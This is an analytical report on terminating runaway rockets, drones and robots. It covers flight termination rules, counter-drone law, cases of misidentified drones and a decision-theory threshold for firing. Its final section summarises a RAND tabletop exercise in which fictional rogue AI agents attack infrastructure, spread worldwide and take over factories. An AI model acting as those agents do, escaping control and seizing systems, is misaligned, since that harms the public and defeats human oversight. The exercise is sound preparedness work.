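On 5 November 2026 the FAA proposed rule changes that would clarify when an operator must abort a flight and set conditions for switching the abort system off and on during a mission. Comments were due by 9 December, according to the legal briefing *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), and a broader overhaul is planned for 2027.

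### From a safety officer to a computer on board

For decades a flight safety officer watched the rocket's position and sent any destruct command by radio. At US military ranges, staff tracked the flight using radar, telemetry (measurements the rocket sends back) and other data, according to Defense Daily. Part 450 requires every operator to specify, by name or job title, who may issue an abort command, to give them direct access to the live data they need, and to record safety-critical communications. By contrast, the public accounts of the 1956 Hellcat and the 2009 Reaper do not identify who gave the order to fire.

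Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that an officer typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an automated system takes milliseconds. For the invented rocket above, a five-second delay made a difference of 27 km.

The automated system first flew from the US Eastern Range in Florida on 19 February 2017, aboard a SpaceX Falcon 9, according to Patrick Space Force Base's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*. Gifford's *New automated system ensures launch safety* describes it as a separate device on the rocket that takes readings from its own sensors and the vehicle's. Before launch, engineers load it with the limits for that mission. In flight, it compares the rocket's movements with these limits and fires the explosives if the rocket breaks one. It needs no radio link, so it keeps working after the rocket passes over the horizon.

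People still decide when to destroy the machine, but they do so before the flight. Wayne Monteith, who commanded the range in 2017, called the first flight "very tense" although he had studied the data and trusted the system. He said that if something had gone wrong, he would have been the one who had approved it.

Designers also have to choose what the device should do if it breaks down. It can do nothing, which might let a stray rocket keep flying, or it can destroy a rocket that may be healthy. On rockets without a crew, engineers generally prefer to risk destroying a healthy rocket, according to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024). With astronauts on board, a single fault must not set off the explosives, and designers have to consider a delay for the crew to escape and a way for people to override the computer.

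### Starship, April 2023

SpaceX launched its uncrewed Starship rocket, 120 metres tall and the most powerful ever to fly, from Boca Chica in Texas on 20 April 2023. Only 30 of the 33 engines in the lower stage were running at lift-off. Leaking propellant then caused fires at the base of the rocket, which eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer. Foust reports in *Starship after the dust settles* that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds into the flight.

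Starship climbed to about 39 km over the Gulf of Mexico, lost height and began to tumble. The automated system then issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected, according to a SpaceX statement that Tesla Oracle reprinted, but the rocket kept tumbling in one piece.

The rocket broke up 237.474 seconds after its engines ignited. SpaceX called the delay between the destruct command and the breakup "unexpected" but did not say how long it lasted. The usual figure, about 40 seconds, comes from an audio chat Musk gave for paying subscribers nine days after the launch. If Musk was right, the command came about 197 seconds into the flight, nearly two minutes after the rocket lost its steering. Foust writes that controllers sent the command, but SpaceX and the FAA say the system issued it automatically, and they were in a better position to know.

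The automatic destruct system was only partly responsible for the rocket's explosion, which CBS News credited to the system and put at an altitude of about 18 miles (29 km). Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another space company who studied the video frame by frame, marvelled that SpaceX could "explode a bomb right next to oxygen and methane, and nothing happened". Musk thought that the thicker air lower down had helped to break the rocket apart, and that the system needed more detonation cord to rupture the tanks, particularly at high altitude.

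The wreckage fell into the sea. At its top speed of about 1,400 mph, the rocket could travel 25 km in 40 seconds. A similar delay just after lift-off, with the rocket heading for the spectators, could have been catastrophic.

The FAA (2023) closed the investigation with a letter dated 7 September, which classed the flight as a mishap. The letter confirmed that the rocket had left its expected path, that the automated system had issued the command, and that the rocket broke up after an "unexpected delay", but it doesn't give the length of the delay. SpaceX had carried out the investigation under FAA oversight, and its report listed 63 corrective actions. They included a stronger launch pad, redesigns to prevent leaks and fires, and more analysis and testing of the termination system. The licence had covered a single launch, and to get permission for another, SpaceX had to show the FAA that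 it had carried out the corrective actions.

SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the self-destruct system, and Starship flew again on 18 November 2023. The lower stage exploded soon after it separated, and SpaceX then lost contact with the upper stage. Company officials said the self-destruct system appeared to have blown up the upper stage, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The detonators and the software had worked in April. The system failed because the explosive was wrongly assumed to be enough to break up the rocket, the kind of error that tests of separate components can miss. A robot's emergency stop could fail in the same way if it sent the right signal to a brake that was too weak to hold the robot.

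A more recent Starship flight, on 13 November 2026, ended in a more controlled way. The lower stage was returning to be caught by its launch tower when it detected a problem with its guidance. It steered away from the coast, hovered over the water and cut its engines, and then the termination system fired, according to *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch*. Moving a faulty machine away from people before destroying it is a good plan if the machine can still steer.

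### Large drones

Part 450 covers only launch and re-entry vehicles, so it does not require a termination system on a drone that takes off from a runway. Test ranges have their own safety rules, and some large drones have carried termination systems there, but it is not clear that every range requires one or applies the same standard. In the opinion of Scott Forney of General Atomics Electromagnetic Systems, which makes automated termination units, the industry needs to be able to keep a failed "launch or aeronautical vehicle" away from populated areas (Aerotech News, *GA autonomous flight termination units demonstrated during Navy/Army hypersonic rocket test flight*, 2022).

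Termination systems also create risks. In March 1999 a US Air Force Global Hawk, a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 35 metres, crashed in California after it picked up a termination signal from another test range. An enemy could try to crash a drone this way on purpose.

An automated system might have ended the 2009 Reaper's flight before it got near the border, without a control link or a fighter jet. But military drones fly where people jam and fake satellite positioning signals. If a drone followed the rockets' rule on invalid tracking data, an enemy with a jammer might be able to make it destroy itself. The rule is better suited to a range that controls its own airspace and radio frequencies than to a war.

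### What carries over to robots on the ground

A rocket that loses its engines is still high up, moving fast and full of fuel, whereas a wheeled robot that loses power rolls to a halt. An emergency stop therefore serves the same purpose for the robot as flight termination does for a rocket, and explosives would add very little.

Such charges would also be dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot carried a charge that could injure anyone within an area of 50 m², and the pavement had one person for every 10 m². Setting it off would injure about five people, which is 500 times the level at which Part 450 requires a highly reliable system on a rocket. If a company had 1,000 such robots and each charge went off by accident once in 10,000 days, there would be an explosion every ten days on average. The company would also have to pay for the charges, test them and protect the trigger from hackers. A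 robot among pedestrians is more like a rocket carrying astronauts than one without a crew, because its designers must also guard against destroying it by mistake.

The limit line is harder to apply to robots. Physics largely determines where a rocket will fall once its engines stop, and towns stay where they are. A delivery robot can change direction at any moment, and so can the people around it. A company can still draw a line along the riverbank and have the robot stop before it. But once staff had moved the dancing robot in Cupertino beside a table, no line on a floor plan would have helped, because the robot scattered the tableware from where it stood.

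Designers could instead make the robot stop whenever someone comes within a set distance, say a metre. This works for some factory robots, but a robot that serves soup has to come closer than that, and a delivery robot on a busy pavement would hardly move.

Part 450 also allows physical containment, which suits some robots better. The operator shows that the vehicle has too little energy to carry any danger outside a given area, then clears the public from that area and controls access to it. In October 2026 the FAA proposed to let operators define the area from the vehicle's energy alone, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*. A factory fence contains a robot in much the same way, provided the fence can withstand it. Someone testing an unfamiliar humanoid could fit it with a small battery, put a strong barrier around it and keep everyone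 outside the barrier.

The paperwork is the easiest part of the rocket rules to apply to robots. Before its robots leave the depot, a delivery company can name the person who may stop them, decide how long a loss of contact is acceptable, and test whether the stop control works on a loaded robot on a slope. It can also copy the requirement to deal with any anomaly that affects public safety before the next flight. The restaurant in Cupertino put its robot back to work with a slower dance, but under that requirement it would first have had to deal with the fact that three people had been unable to switch the robot off.

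## Who may use force, and what happens when the wrong machine is hit

A company that destroys its own rocket has a licence and a written plan, and it doesn't have to answer to another owner. Most people who encounter an out-of-control robot do not own it. A pedestrian or a police officer may have a good reason to break one and still commit a crime by doing so. Whether it is a crime depends on who they are, what kind of machine it is and what it was about to do.

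A robot's owner has the most freedom to use force against it. A delivery company may switch off, destroy or scrap its own robot, as long as this endangers nobody. It may not, for example, shoot at the robot on a busy pavement. The company must also preserve any evidence that a court or an investigator will need.

### Breaking somebody else's robot

The law treats a robot on the ground as property, whatever its moral standing. Damaging it on purpose is normally a crime, and the owner can sue for the cost.

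In the United States, the usual defence is necessity. The person who broke the robot argues that breaking it prevented a greater harm, that the harm was about to happen, and that nothing milder would have worked. A bystander who tips over a delivery robot and snaps its axle has a strong defence if the robot was pushing a pram towards a river, but none if it was only blocking the pavement, because they could have walked round it.

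Self-defence is a poor fit when a robot is simply malfunctioning. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, allows force against another person to stop that person's unlawful force. A robot with a jammed wheel is not a person and cannot act unlawfully. If a hijacker is steering the robot at someone, the attack is unlawful and the victim may break the robot to stop it. A bystander rarely has to work out whether the robot is malfunctioning or hijacked, because self-defence or another defence will usually cover anyone who reasonably believed that it was about to hurt somebody.

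German law is unusually clear about who pays for damage done to avert a danger. Section 228 of the Civil Code lets people damage the thing that poses the danger, if the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. They owe compensation only if the danger was their own fault. Under section 904, if they damage something that had nothing to do with the danger, its owner can claim compensation. So a bystander who tips over a runaway robot owes nothing, but one who jams a neighbour's bicycle under its wheels may have to pay for the bicycle.

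People can also be wrong about the danger. In "Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones" (2015), the legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo argue that the public often cannot tell what a robot is able to do, so that violent self-help may be legally reasonable even when the threat is slight or absent. This is generous to frightened people, who tend to see intentions in machines that have none. Their proposed remedy is better: lights and markings that show what a robot can do, and a serial number that identifies its owner. (Whether the authorities should encourage the public to attack robots is a separate matter, which officials have debated in an exercise.)

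Emergency services have more help with robotaxis. California requires driverless-car companies to give them a plan explaining how to reach the company's remote staff, tell whether a car is driving itself, turn off self-driving and move the car off the road. Since July 2026, the state has also required a two-way voice link in each car and a dedicated telephone line for responders. If responders send an electronic message marking off an emergency area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

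In January 2023, a car belonging to the robotaxi firm Cruise drove towards San Francisco firefighters' hoses at a fire. City officials told the state regulator that the crew could not stop it until they smashed a front window. This was a very clear case of necessity, because a broken window does much less harm than a fire left without water.

### Drones count as aircraft

US federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and section 32 of the federal criminal code makes destroying an aircraft in flight a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In July 2015 William Merideth of Hillview, Kentucky, shot down a drone over his garden. A state judge dismissed the charges against him, reasoning that the drone had invaded his privacy, but that ruling cannot settle whether the shooting was legal under federal law.

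The same law long barred police from acting against drones. Only four federal departments had that authority: Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy (ASIS International, *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*, 2026). The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, extended it to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison authorities. The Act exempts them from section 32 and from the federal ban on wiretapping, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). It also widened the powers of the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which since 2018 had been limited to protecting designated sites (Congressional Research Service, *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*, 2026).

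Officers need training to use the new powers. An online course qualifies them to detect drones and warn their pilots, but most need a two-week residential course, run by the FBI in Alabama, to jam, seize or destroy a drone. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026. By 20 June, drones had already entered restricted airspace around the football World Cup's US venues more than 600 times. Contractors cannot qualify, so a stadium's private guards have no special right to shoot at a drone.

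The detailed rules, in the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, took effect in July 2026. Before acting against a drone, officers must reasonably conclude that it poses a "credible threat", meaning a risk to people or property that they can put into words. Signs of a threat include flying in restricted airspace, failing to respond to warnings and manoeuvring evasively. A drone whose receiver has failed cannot respond to any warning, so a lack of response is weak evidence of hostility. It is better evidence of danger, because nobody can steer such a drone away from a crowd.

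Officers must also use the least disruptive method that works, and warn the pilot first if they have the time and equipment. They must not act if doing so would put the public at more risk than the drone does, including the risks of falling debris and harm to other aircraft. The official who approves an operation cannot be the one who fires. An agency must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system that can stop drones, and report any use of it within 48 hours.

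Jamming a drone's radio may be gentler than shooting it, but its legal basis is in dispute. The Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully with licensed radio signals. On 2 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave qualifying agencies permission to use approved counter-drone systems for 180 days, and its staff ruled that officers acting under the new scheme share the federal government's immunity. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, challenged these actions in August, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains. It argues that Congress chose not to exempt local police from the ban and that the permission does too little to protect lawful communications. The second argument has some force, since a jammer is little help to a hospital or a bus company if it also blocks their signals.

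These local powers expire on 31 December 2031 unless Congress extends them, according to the FCC (2026).

### Wider powers for soldiers in Lithuania

In July 2025 two drones entered Lithuania from Belarus, one of them carrying explosives. On 23 September the Lithuanian parliament voted to let the armed forces shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. Earlier law set narrower conditions, so soldiers might have had to establish that a drone was dangerous while it was crossing the country. Now they only need to establish that it is there without permission. This makes the legal decision quicker, but soldiers still have to find the drone, consider what is underneath it and hit it.

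Such a broad power would be much harder to defend if people were on board. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because that would treat the passengers as mere objects. The court did not object on that ground to shooting down an uncrewed aircraft, but it also found that parliament had lacked the power to pass the law.

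### Firing at a weapon in war

In an armed conflict, soldiers may destroy enemy weapons, including a weapon that has lost its operator. The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties described here. A robot is an object under these rules, so it has none of the protections of a wounded or surrendering soldier. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual states that the rules on attacks bind people and not weapons.

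*Distinction* requires soldiers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An armed enemy drone normally qualifies even after its link fails. A civilian delivery robot that strays into a trench does not, unless, for example, someone is using it to carry ammunition.

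*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That harm includes damage to a house below an enemy drone, but not damage to the drone, which isn't civilian property. The military advantage of destroying a drone can be smaller if the drone has lost its operator. For example, destroying an armed drone that is drifting out to sea with nobody able to command it brings little advantage, and that could not justify much risk to a fishing village.

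*Precaution* requires the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

These duties are hard to apply when a military shoots down its own machine, as the US Air Force did with the Reaper in 2009. The Protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary, so on a strict reading this is not an attack. But militaries must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and that surely includes taking care that a large drone doesn't fall on them. The people who launch a weapon are also responsible, because launching one that they cannot direct at a specific military objective is an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits.

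### The drone shot down near Fort Hancock

In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, a small Texas town on the Mexican border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which works alongside the soldiers on the border.

CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* and Military Times (2026) date the shot to Wednesday 25 February, but *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) dates it to Thursday. The discrepancy may arise because Congress was notified on Thursday and the FAA closed more airspace around the town that day.

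The soldiers suspected a threat because CBP had not told the military that it was flying a drone in the area, according to an unnamed Pentagon official cited in Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*. The official was giving an initial assessment, and the investigation was still open. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also reports that CBP had not notified the military's border task force.

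In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby. KERA News' *Pentagon mistakenly brings down Border Patrol drone in West Texas, lawmakers say* (2026) notes that the statement did not identify the drone as the government's own. The statement also did not assign responsibility to any of the three agencies.

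The soldiers had some reason to be suspicious. Officials had told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, and smugglers use drones to carry drugs and watch patrols. But CBP also uses drones to watch the border, so a CBP drone was an obvious possibility. CBP could have announced the flight, and the military could have asked about it.

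The agencies had also had a warning about two weeks earlier, when CBP staff near El Paso fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon. DefenseScoop (2026) reported at the time that border troops had trained the staff to use it but were not authorised to shoot down drones in that area themselves. The administration said that cartel drones had entered US airspace. Funk and Toropin reported that the laser hit nothing, while DefenseScoop reported that it shot down an object later identified as Mylar party balloons. Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026) report in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* that the FAA, which had not finished reviewing the laser's risks, ordered a ten-day closure of the city's airspace but lifted it after about eight hours.

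Three leading House Democrats blamed the White House for the Fort Hancock shot, saying it had sidestepped a bill to train operators and improve coordination. Senator Tammy Duckworth called for the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, also said that coordination had fallen "far below what should have happened".

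On 7 and 8 March, officials tested the Army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds and flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that a safety system would block the shot. The laser shut itself off once because it picked up a signal from an unrelated aircraft flying to Albuquerque. In April, after concluding that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft, the FAA and the Pentagon signed an agreement on its use.

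The tests mostly addressed the danger to airliners, which had worried the FAA after El Paso. At Fort Hancock no airliners were nearby, and the soldiers hit the drone they were aiming at but were wrong about whose it was. Colonel Scott McLellan, of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told DefenseScoop that the safety system had also prevented shots in tests with friendly and unknown aircraft. The system could help protect a government drone that transmits an identifying signal, but a shared list of planned flights would be cheaper and would cover drones that send no signal.

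The military was using the laser again by late August, when it shot down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). By early September the total had reached 11 in less than two weeks, according to *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (CBS News, 2026). Military officials supplied these figures, as well as the reported 75% drop in drones probing the border. The laser may well have deterred smugglers, but two weeks is a short time in which to measure that.

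### The drone that nobody assessed at Tower 22

The opposite mistake may have led to the deaths of three US soldiers on 28 January 2024. A drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia struck Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, while most of the 350 troops there were asleep. The next day, two unnamed officials said in what they called a preliminary account that troops at the base might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

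The Army's final inquiry gave a different account, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). The report was based on the released pages, which make up less than half of the 4,500-page file. At 5.30 a.m. the night crew were watching a US drone come in to land. A minute later their radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered the base to take cover. The drone hit the living quarters at 5.35, killing three people and wounding more than 70 others.

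The published findings do not show that the crew mistook the attacking drone for a friendly one. The friendly drone may have distracted them, as some of them told investigators. They said they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they judged to be birds or too far away to matter. The radar did not classify what it detected. The militia may also have timed the attack to coincide with the friendly drone's landing.

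About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a warning that militias were discussing an attack. But an enlisted soldier instead of an officer was in charge of the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". After the attack, the Army shortened the night shift from 12 hours to 8 and assigned more leaders to the base.

If the crew had recognised the drone, they could have sounded the alarm but could not have shot it down. Four months earlier, the Army's regional command had refused Tower 22 a system that could shoot down drones, and the base had only electronic equipment for disabling them or throwing them off course.

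### How sure to be before firing

Reducing the risk of one of these mistakes raises the risk of the other if nothing else changes. Soldiers will hit friendly drones if they fire at every unknown one, but they will let some attackers through if they wait until they are certain. Decision theory offers a simple rule for balancing the two risks.

Let *p* be the probability that an unidentified drone is a real threat, C1 the cost of shooting a harmless one and C2 the cost of missing a real threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Firing is better when:

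*p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1

which is the same as:

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a wrongful shot does 30 units of harm and a missed threat does 270. Firing then does less expected harm than holding fire if the probability that the machine is a threat is above 30 / (30 + 270), or 10%.

A soldier who follows this rule will often shoot harmless drones. Of 100 drones that each have a 10% chance of being a threat, about 90 will be harmless. Shooting all 100 causes a loss of 90 × 30 = 2,700, the same as letting the ten real threats through. So a mistaken shot like the one near Fort Hancock does not by itself prove that firing was a bad decision.

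The formula assumes that every shot works and that the only choices are to fire or do nothing. Changing those assumptions, or the costs, changes the answer a great deal:

| Situation | Cost of a wrongful shot | Cost of a missed threat | Fire when the probability of a threat exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shot works | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| A shot stops only half of real threats | 30 | 270 | 18% |
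| The base can sound an alarm instead | 30 | 270, or 90 after an alarm | 24% |
| The target may be a crewed aircraft | 2,700 | 270 | 91% |

In the second row, firing prevents only half the expected loss, so the threshold is 30 / (30 + 135). Including harm from debris would raise the threshold further, because wreckage falls on people whether or not the drone was hostile.

The third row is closest to Tower 22. If an alarm causes a loss of 1 in sleep and reduces the loss from a real attack from 270 to 90, because people are in the bunkers, its expected loss is 1 + 90*p*. Sounding it is better than doing nothing once the probability of a threat exceeds about 0.6%, and better than firing until the probability reaches 24%. Having an alarm therefore makes it right to act at a much lower probability, but to shoot only at a much higher one. An unknown object on radar, 90 minutes after a warning of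 an attack, very probably justified an alarm.

The formula also treats *p* as known. In practice, tired people estimate it from poor radar, and an enemy can manipulate the estimate by sending a drone in behind a friendly one. Soldiers on a base gain most of the safety from a low threshold, while most of the debris falls on people living outside the fence.

The formula does not require evidence about the particular drone. If most unknown drones at some spot on the border belong to smugglers, and smugglers' drones count as threats, the formula could recommend shooting every unknown drone there. Under the federal rule for local police, officers cannot act on a pattern alone and also need a current sign that this drone poses a risk. A new detection at the usual place and time can help provide that sign, but a CBP drone on a regular patrol might meet the requirement too.

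The biggest omission is the option to try to identify the drone before deciding whether to fire. At a probability of 10%, firing and holding fire both have an expected loss of 27. A check that always identified the drone in time would remove that loss, so it would be worth up to 27, almost the full loss from a wrongful shot. Near Fort Hancock, the check could have been a phone call to CBP. The crew at Tower 22 had about four minutes between the radar contact and the explosion, so any check would have had to be quick, and they could have sounded the alarm first.

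## What officials chose in an exercise about a robot insurgency

The crew at Tower 22 had to judge a single unknown object, but a government could one day have to judge an attack through thousands of machines at once, without knowing who was behind it. In 2025 researchers at RAND ran an exercise on that problem four times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise in detail. The whole scenario is fictional, including the deaths.

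Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players needed no preparation. Each player represented the interests of an assigned post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were in 2025.

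In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The name "robot insurgency" is slightly misleading because the agents are software, so destroying a robot that one of them is using would not destroy the agent.

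### Who was to blame

What the players wanted to do depended on who they thought had attacked.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Partner |

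The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A president who sends forces towards Taiwan can hardly ask Beijing to cooperate closely on network security at the same time. The operator of a single robot has an easier choice, because stopping the robot before finding the cause rarely offends anyone.

Players in every run therefore wanted the government to get faster at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate or accidental, and asked for a back channel to China on rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

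Because players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they favoured more aggressive responses, as well as preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Grounding drones for a day makes sense in that situation, but mobilising against a country that may have had nothing to do with the attack is more worrying.

### Steps that suited any attacker

Players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which they thought right whoever was responsible. They chose three:

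- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command and communications
- isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

An invented example shows why such steps are attractive. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and the numbers are units of harm.

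| Response this week | Harm if China did it | Harm if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Work with China against the AI | 80 | 10 |
| Take only steps that suit either cause | 40 | 35 |

If the committee thinks there is a 60% chance that China did it, the first two options each have an expected harm of 52. The third has an expected harm of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 35 = 38. Nobody who knew the cause would choose the third option, but with these numbers it is the best choice whenever the probability that China did it is between about 38% and 76%.

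The label "no-regret" therefore understates the risks of these steps. Isolating a data centre may cut off a hospital that stores its records there, whoever the attacker was. Of the three steps, only the plan for neutralising robots has little downside if it turns out to be unnecessary.

### Machines nobody had counted

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were vulnerable, and they would also have needed to know which ones were in use across the country. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors to decide what infrastructure to disconnect first. That list has entries as broad as energy, so it is little help in choosing specific systems.

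Private companies make and run most of these machines, so the government would need their help at short notice. Many robots are imported, and their makers may be abroad. Some players suggested building hard-wired shutdown switches into the machines in case the software was compromised.

In two runs, when players looked back at what the government could have done earlier, they raised concerns about security and civil rights. These concerns seem justified, because a government that can stop every car in a city could also stop cars on their way to a protest, and anyone who stole its codes could do the same.

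### Fighting an agent with no known aim

Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to capture copies of the AI model and study them. A counterattack could conflict with this, because wiping a data centre may destroy the copy they needed to learn how the agents spread.

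Players asked for rules of engagement, which tell forces when and how they may fight. Existing rules would help only partly, because an AI agent running a factory is not an enemy soldier, and the factory's machines may belong to a friendly company that wants them back undamaged.

The players also wanted to better understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it. This is reasonable if the agents make plans, but the players knew only what the agents had done. People readily see intentions in moving triangles, and a committee could just as easily believe that an AI has a grievance when it doesn't.

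In every run, at least some players thought that defending against such attacks would also require AI, and they wanted a plan for developing it during the attack.

### Should civilians destroy robots?

Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players argued that the threat was large enough to justify something like civil defence, in which civilians might destroy machines that could pose a risk. Others replied that such vigilantism could destroy systems needed to end the crisis and could escalate the damage. Neither group reached a consensus, but both agreed that the government would need to communicate well whatever it decided.

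The first side has a point, since Vermeer and colleagues warn that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting people from them. A neighbour can find a nearby delivery robot faster than a federal agency can.

But the neighbour can't see whether a robot is compromised. Suppose an attacker controls one robot in 50, which would do $100,000 of damage, and each robot costs $10,000 to replace. Destroying all 50 would cost $500,000 and prevent $100,000 of damage. If the compromised robot would instead do $1 million of harm, because it might kill someone, destroying all 50 would be worthwhile. So the argument from scale could be right if the attack is harmful enough.

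The loss may also be greater than the replacement price. Vermeer and colleagues note that if robots have taken over much of the repair work on infrastructure, there may be too few trained people to do it after an attack. A crowd that destroys every robot it finds might destroy the ones that could restore the water supply.

A milder instruction to keep away from moving machines, switch off your own if you can reach the switch safely, and report the rest would address much of both arguments. Switching off a healthy robot means losing a few hours' work. It also avoids most of the legal trouble, since the mere possibility that a robot poses a risk is a weak basis for a defence of necessity.

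Any instruction would also have to be believable. Players in one run pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A message telling people to destroy the machines at the waterworks might therefore come from the AI.

### One software update away

Robots of the same model usually run the same software, and their makers can often update it remotely. Vermeer and colleagues argue that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. The most dangerous would be robots that move well, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a human can.

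They suggest several safeguards and acknowledge that each would involve trade-offs. One is to let robots install updates only when they are parked and wired to an authorised charging station. This would make it harder for a stranger to send malicious software by radio, and a faulty update would not take effect while the robot was crossing a road. But if an attacker has broken into the maker's servers, the malicious update may arrive through the charging station's cable.

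Makers could limit that damage by releasing updates slowly. If a maker with a million robots updates 1% of them a day and notices a malicious update on the third day, the update has reached 30,000 robots instead of all of them. A slow release would not catch malicious code that waits for a set date, and urgent security fixes would need a faster route, which an attacker could also try to use.

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest blocking wireless signals except from authorised sources, and giving authorised people an encrypted link for steering a malfunctioning or hijacked robot. A robot told to shut down would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. This is more sensible than stopping every robot immediately. However, an attacker could also target the receiver for shutdown commands, like the one in the Global Hawk.

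Another proposal is to keep AGI out of robots' control systems and use narrower AI for tasks such as navigation. Vermeer and colleagues would also ban weaponised, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian uses. They accept that bans are hard to enforce, because malicious builders would ignore them and legitimate companies might obey a ban's wording while evading its purpose.

Vermeer and colleagues' most convincing idea is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that vacuums floors does not need hands, and one that weeds a garden does not need to run. A limit on strength or speed still helps even if every password fails, as long as it is in the hardware and an update can't remove it. But these limits make a robot less useful, and people buy humanoids because they can do many jobs. They concede that there are few if any ways to restrict combinations of abilities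 without economic harm.

### How much four runs can show

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The mix varied greatly between runs. The third had one person with government experience and 11 analysts, while the fourth had only current and former officials. Smith and colleagues do not say which two groups argued about civilians, so the disagreement may have been among people who have never advised a president.

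The organisers also deliberately emphasised loss of control, and in the second turn they told players as a fact that AI agents were responsible. A real committee would more likely hear from disagreeing agencies that AI agents were probably responsible. The exercise therefore provides no evidence about how likely a rogue agent is, and little about how officials would behave if the cause were still in doubt a week later.

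The exercise also did not test whether any choice would have worked. RAND had written the second turn in advance, so the agents spread regardless of what the players recommended. The findings are RAND analysts' summaries of what players discussed and wanted, and Smith and colleagues call them an "initial view". Smith and colleagues suggest that future exercises could let players trace the attack quickly, to see how much this helps. Smith and Vermeer worked on both RAND publications, so the exercise is not independent support for the warning about software updates.

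The players' questions are better evidence than their answers. Although the four groups had different members, they all asked who was responsible and which machines they could shut down. Even someone who doubts the scenario can check whether the government has a list of those machines.

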